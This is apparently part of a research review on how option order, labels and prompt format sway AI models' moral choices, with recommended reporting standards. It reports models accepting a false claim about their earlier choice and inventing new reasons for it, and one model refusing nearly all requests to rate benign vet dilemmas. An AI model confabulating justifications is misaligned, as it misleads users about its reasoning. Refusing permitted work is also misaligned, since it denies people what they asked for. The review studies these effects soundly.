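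Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people will even explain choices they didn't make. In the original experiments, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of cases, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. People noticed more often, in 33 to 50% of cases, when researchers reversed their stated moral and political attitudes, but some still argued for the opposite of what they had said.

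Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing replies from AI models. After each choice, Wu showed them the chosen reply on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected reply instead. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rejected reply and praised it as specific and accurate, even though it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

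Some justifications were invented to fit the swapped text. Others described the reply the person had actually chosen, even though the person hadn't reported a problem, and some were too vague to match either reply. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but most of them still didn't report most of the swaps they were shown.

Wu gave fifteen models a similar test. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. A model that accepted the claim could reverse its argument completely. DeepSeek-V3, for example, first criticised a reply as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear.

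These models had an advantage over the people because their earlier answer and explanation were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false claims. Models were also easier to mislead when their original preference was weak, so they may be most likely to justify either option when a moral choice is close.

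### Philosophers' principles can follow their verdicts

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order in which moral philosophers saw cases affected both their verdicts and which general principles they endorsed afterwards. The study varied the order of whole cases, not of options. Its results suggest that even people whose job includes stating and defending principles don't always keep them steady.

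The result resembles the trapdoor example, in which the model's principle changes along with its choice. The philosophers may have generalised from the verdicts they had just given. Someone who has just judged two cases to be equivalent has reason to doubt any principle that treats them differently. Generalising in this way need not be dishonest or even careless, because philosophers often test principles against their judgments of cases. But a principle reached this way can't independently support a verdict that case order influenced.

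Most of the experiments described so far start a new conversation for each question, so the model has no earlier verdicts to generalise from. To match the philosophers' study, researchers would have to present several dilemmas in one conversation, in an order that varies between conversations, and then ask the model which principles it accepts.

### Are the effects larger in people or in models?

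According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, researchers don't yet know whether people or models are more affected by option order on moral questions, or by superficial changes to prompts more generally.

The most direct comparison between people and models comes from a non-moral task. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), both chose items from a list. When the list was in random order, most models chose almost evenly across positions, while people showed a stronger position bias. A person may tire of reading a long list and settle for something near the top, whereas a model processes the whole list before it answers. That advantage would probably shrink in a dilemma with only two short options.

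The stocking experiment allows a very rough comparison between people and models when the options are exactly tied. Among people who chose one of the two end pairs, nearly 80% took the one on the right, a pull of almost 0.6 towards the last position. Huang estimates that the pull at a tie is smaller in Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning (0.43) and close to zero in GPT-5.4 mini. The human figure excludes everyone who chose a middle pair, so it overstates the effect of swapping two options. The tasks also have little in common beyond the tie. A proper comparison would give people and models the same dilemmas in both orders, with the same labels, and ask both for their reasons.

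## Can averaging over orders, or asking in free text, recover a model's moral view?

Averaging over both orders usually shows which option a model favors, and asking it to answer in free text gives similar results for most of the recent models tested. Neither method makes a single answer reliable, and an average can look more consistent than the individual answers.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a model would choose an outcome 60% of the time if position had no effect. If listing the outcome first adds 20 percentage points and listing it second subtracts 20, the model chooses it 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to 60%. Averaging cancels the position effect even if the researcher doesn't know its size or direction.

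Stronger pulls don't cancel as completely, because a probability can't go above 100%. Under the logistic formula that Huang fitted to models' answers, a model with a stance of 0.2 and a decisiveness of 0.2 would choose its preferred outcome 73% of the time if order had no effect. The table shows how the average changes as the model becomes more susceptible to order.

| Susceptibility to order | Preferred outcome first | Preferred outcome second | Average |
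|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The average favours the same outcome in every row, but in the last row it makes a clear preference look like near indifference. A researcher who compared only two models' averages could therefore mistake a difference in position pull for a difference in values.

Averaging also removes only the biases the researcher has balanced for. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning avoided "yes" in both printed orders of Huang's yes-no questions, so averaging over the orders leaves that bias in place. To cancel it, the researcher would also need to word the questions so that "yes" stands for each outcome equally often.

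More options require more orders. An early study, *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024), asked three models, all now obsolete, whether a person should do something, and also let them answer that they couldn't decide. It ran all six orders of the three answers five times each, or 30 calls per dilemma in each language. Four options would have 24 orders. Rotating the list takes fewer calls but leaves each option with the same neighbours. Three options then need only three orders, and four need only four, to put every option in every position once.

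### A user still gets one answer

In the first example above, a user who lists the outcome first has an 80% chance of being told to choose it, and a user who lists it second has a 40% chance. Counterbalancing gives the researcher a better estimate, 60%, but doesn't change the advice either user gets.

An average near 50% is the least useful to a user. Claude Opus 4.8 split evenly on one of the Korean dilemmas because it consistently chose one option in one order and the other option when the order was reversed, so two people with the same problem could have got opposite advice.

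Software that acts on a model's choice can counterbalance by asking the question in both orders. It can accept the answer only if the model chooses the same outcome both times, and refer the other cases to a person. A match is only weak evidence of a firm view, because a model that answered at random would pass this check half the time.

### Do a model's choices fit a ranking?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tested whether models' moral choices have a consistent structure before any averaging. The researchers queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026.

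The models compared one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each of which violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Examples include a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, a professor giving a student a bad grade because he dislikes him, and the US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six blocks, using people's ratings of how serious each one was. Each block has one description per principle, and pairing all seven with one another gives 21 pairs.

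The researchers switched reasoning off, presented each pair in both orders, and used the probabilities for the model's first token to measure how likely it was to call each situation morally worse. With five models, six blocks and two orders, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

The study tests whether a model's choices within each set are transitive. If a model picks the traps as worse than the unfair grade, and the grade as worse than the joke, it should pick the traps as worse than the joke. If it picks the joke instead, no ranking of the three acts can describe its choices. The researchers argue that such a model can't have chosen by weighing how wrong each act is. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model did weigh this, since it could rank the acts by something that has nothing to do with morality.

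Because the choices are probabilities, the study uses three versions of the test. The weak version requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The strict version raises this to 90%. The mixture version allows the model to switch between rankings, sometimes putting fairness first and sometimes care, but it still limits the probabilities. If the traps beat the grade 90% of the time and the grade beats the joke 90% of the time, both must hold in the same ranking at least 80% of the time, so the traps must beat the joke at least 80% of the time.

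| Model | Sets passing the weak test (of 12) | Strict test | Mixture test | Blocks with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 36 of the 60 sets passed the weak test, 8 the strict test and 13 the mixture test. DeepSeek V3.2 usually had a ranking but never followed it decisively. The mixture test is hard to pass for models that almost always follow one ranking. A model that followed one ranking on 99%, 99% and 92% of its choices among three acts would fail, because the last figure would have to be at least 98%. This helps explain why GPT-5.2 passed the strict test more often than the mixture test.

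### What changed when the order was reversed

The researchers compared the results from the two orders for each model and block. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking, changed which choices formed a circle, or determined whether there was a ranking at all. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result under both orders in three of its six blocks. In two of those blocks it gave the same ranking both times, and in the third it failed in the same way both times.

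The figure of 26 doesn't show how large the changes were, because a single changed pair is enough to alter a ranking. If reversing the order changed the preferred option on 5% of pairs, independently of one another, at least one pair would change in about two thirds of the blocks.

Both orders produced a ranking in 14 of the 30 comparisons, so the published rankings show how much changed in those. In two, the rankings were identical. In seven, all from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, they differed on only one to three of the 21 pairs. In the other five, from Gemini, Grok and Llama 4, the rankings almost completely reversed, with 17 to 20 pairs changed. In the block with the most serious acts, Grok first ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst and the ambassador's joke as the least bad. With the order reversed, it swapped the two and followed the new ranking with at least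 90% probability on every pair.

A bias towards one position doesn't easily explain such reversals. A model that always chose the first situation would change its choice on every pair when the order was reversed, but its choices would form a consistent ranking in only 0.24% of the possible ways to order the situations within the 21 pairs. The article doesn't say how the researchers decided which situation came first in the original order. A mistake in matching the answers "1" and "2" to the situations in the reversed prompts would produce the same pattern. The researchers have published the probabilities, so others can check for this. Until someone does, it is safer to rely on the results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, where the order effects are much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

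### How averaging can create a ranking

The researchers then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, over both orders and all six blocks. With these averages, four of the five models, all but Llama 4, passed both the weak and the mixture test. Gemini was among the four, although it had not passed the mixture test on any of its 12 separate sets. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced identical rankings.

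An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps worse than grade | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Grade worse than joke | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Traps worse than joke | 10% | 100% | 55% |

In the original order, the model ranks the traps above the grade, the grade above the joke and the joke above the traps, which forms a cycle. In the reversed order, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. The averages still form a consistent ranking, with the traps worst and the joke least bad.

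Averaging makes the mixture test especially easy to pass, because it pushes figures with strong position effects towards 50%, where the test is easiest. A model that always answered "1" would average exactly 50% on every pair, as would a model that picked one of the possible rankings at random each time.

According to the study's abstract, the averaged structure matched no individual set. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ by only one pair from a ranking the model gave in a single set. The average therefore describes some of these models' sets fairly well, but far from all of them.

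The study also can't show how much of the problem comes from averaging over orders, because it averages over different descriptions too and doesn't report an average over the two orders for each block. A model may reasonably rank sanctity high when someone eats pizza off a corpse and low when someone propositions strangers in a bar. People also rated the violation of physical care as more serious than the violation of loyalty in every block, so the shared ranking may partly reflect how bad the particular acts were rather than which principle the models value more.

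### Three ways of asking that agree

Huang's results are more encouraging. The study compares three kinds of response to the same dilemmas: ratings of each action, yes-no answers balanced for order and for the meaning of "yes", and free-text decisions. For the free-text decisions, the model read the story and then an instruction such as "You must decide. What would you do?", with no list of options. The instruction had 12 versions. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified each reply by the course of action it chose, or as making no clear commitment.

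Both judges recorded the same clear choice for 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether a reply had committed to a choice. Since judges can have order effects of their own, Huang swapped the order of the options in the judges' instructions, and no recorded choice changed to its opposite. Huang also classified 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with one judge on 88% and the other on 78%. Almost all of these disagreements were also about whether the reply had committed.

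Huang then compared the measures across 18 dilemmas for each model setting. Free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings (ranging from 0.77 to 0.94 across settings) and also 0.87 with balanced yes-no answers. So a model that was willing to break a rule in one dilemma but not in another usually showed the same difference whether it was asked for free text, a rating or a yes-no answer.

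A correlation between the measures doesn't show that they give the same answer. If free text made a model 0.2 more willing to break a rule in every dilemma, the correlation would not change. In some dilemmas, models were strongly for or against breaking the rule, so two methods can correlate strongly overall and still differ on the near-ties, where order matters most. The ratings themselves also vary between equivalent versions, typically by 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1.

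Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the lowest correlation between free-text and yes-no answers, 0.70, and its yes-no answers were among the most biased. Its free-text decisions correlated better with its ratings, at 0.84. This would fit with strong biases flattening the balanced average, although many of this model's yes-no answers were also missing. With reasoning, the correlation between its free-text and yes-no answers rose to 0.91. The free-text comparison leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest position pull in the yes-no questions, so it doesn't test the method where it would be most useful.

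Asking in free text removes the list of options and its labels, but not every kind of order. Huang never changed the story, so the same action always came first. Tennant and colleagues also used free text, and swapping the order of two arguments still reversed 13 to 22% of the recommendations. To rule out such effects, a researcher would have to rewrite each story with the two actions in the opposite order.

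### Why both studies can be right

The two studies test different things. Huang's correlations measure whether differences in how a model treats dilemmas persist when the format changes, and a few changed answers on close dilemmas hardly affect them. The ranking test uses every pair in a set, so one close pair can change the ranking or make a ranking impossible. Its pairs were also closely matched for seriousness, which probably made near-ties common.

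They also average over different things. Huang combines different ways of asking about the same dilemma and keeps the dilemmas separate. *Do large language models rank moral values?* combines different acts that violate the same principle, so its averages depend on the further assumption that the model chooses based on the principle, not the details of each act. A model could have a stable view of every dilemma without having a general ranking of principles.

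Each of Huang's three measures is an average over many prompts. Their agreement shows that such averages can be stable, but not that any individual answer is. The studies share no models, and the ranking study used only immediate answers, while Huang also tested models that reasoned first.

### The question has to ask for a decision

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, shows how much models' moral judgments depend on the instructions given with a dilemma. It uses 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now old, blamed the writer, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

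For 1,200 of these texts, some of them reworded, the researchers also varied the protocol. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt, or sent the dilemma with no instructions. Verdicts under the two protocols with instructions matched in only 67.6% of cases, and verdicts under all three matched in 35.7%.

Part of this is random variation, since repeating the same prompt changed between 4% and 13% of verdicts, depending on the model. On texts the researchers hadn't reworded, asking for the explanation before the verdict rather than after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. The study didn't vary the order of the possible verdicts, so these figures don't include any effect of changing option order.

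Removing the instructions had the largest effect. The model gave no verdict in 21% of replies, and the share that blamed the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Most replies offered support and practical advice. In Huang's study, where the prompt told the model to decide, the model chose a course of action in nearly every reply. Researchers can therefore get a decision from free text if they ask for one, but otherwise the model may be answering a different question.

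Free-text replies also have to be sorted into categories, which is harder for blame than for a choice between two actions. When two people sorted 100 of the replies into the five categories, they agreed on only 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when they judged only whether the writer was at fault. Some of the apparent changes in verdict must therefore be errors in reading the replies.

### What a study should report

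Together, these studies suggest a minimum standard for research that asks models to choose between moral options.

1. **Both orders.** Researchers should present every dilemma equally often in each order and publish the two results separately. If they want to describe a ranking of values, they should test whether each order produces one before they average.
2. **Several sets of labels.** A study should use at least letters and numbers, and within each set it should swap the labels independently of the positions.
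3. **The position pull beside the average.** Both figures need confidence intervals based on the number of dilemmas, and a repeat of identical prompts to show how much the answers vary by chance.
4. **Refusals and unclear replies, counted for each order.** These can depend on settings that seem unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of Huang's 480 requests to rate the actions in two dilemmas about a vet when reasoning was off or at low effort. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none.
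5. **Dates, with some questions repeated later.** Huang recommends asking part of the questions again before combining answers from different dates. It also helps to mix the question formats throughout the collection. Huang worked through them one after another, so a change over time within one model setting can't be separated from a change of format.

Researchers should also record everything the model receives. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line client by default added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each dilemma. Sending requests directly to the provider's API avoids this.

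A small study can meet this standard. Combining three sets of labels, two positions and two ways of assigning the labels gives 12 prompts per dilemma. Running each prompt ten times for 50 dilemmas takes 6,000 calls, less than half a percent of the number Huang made.
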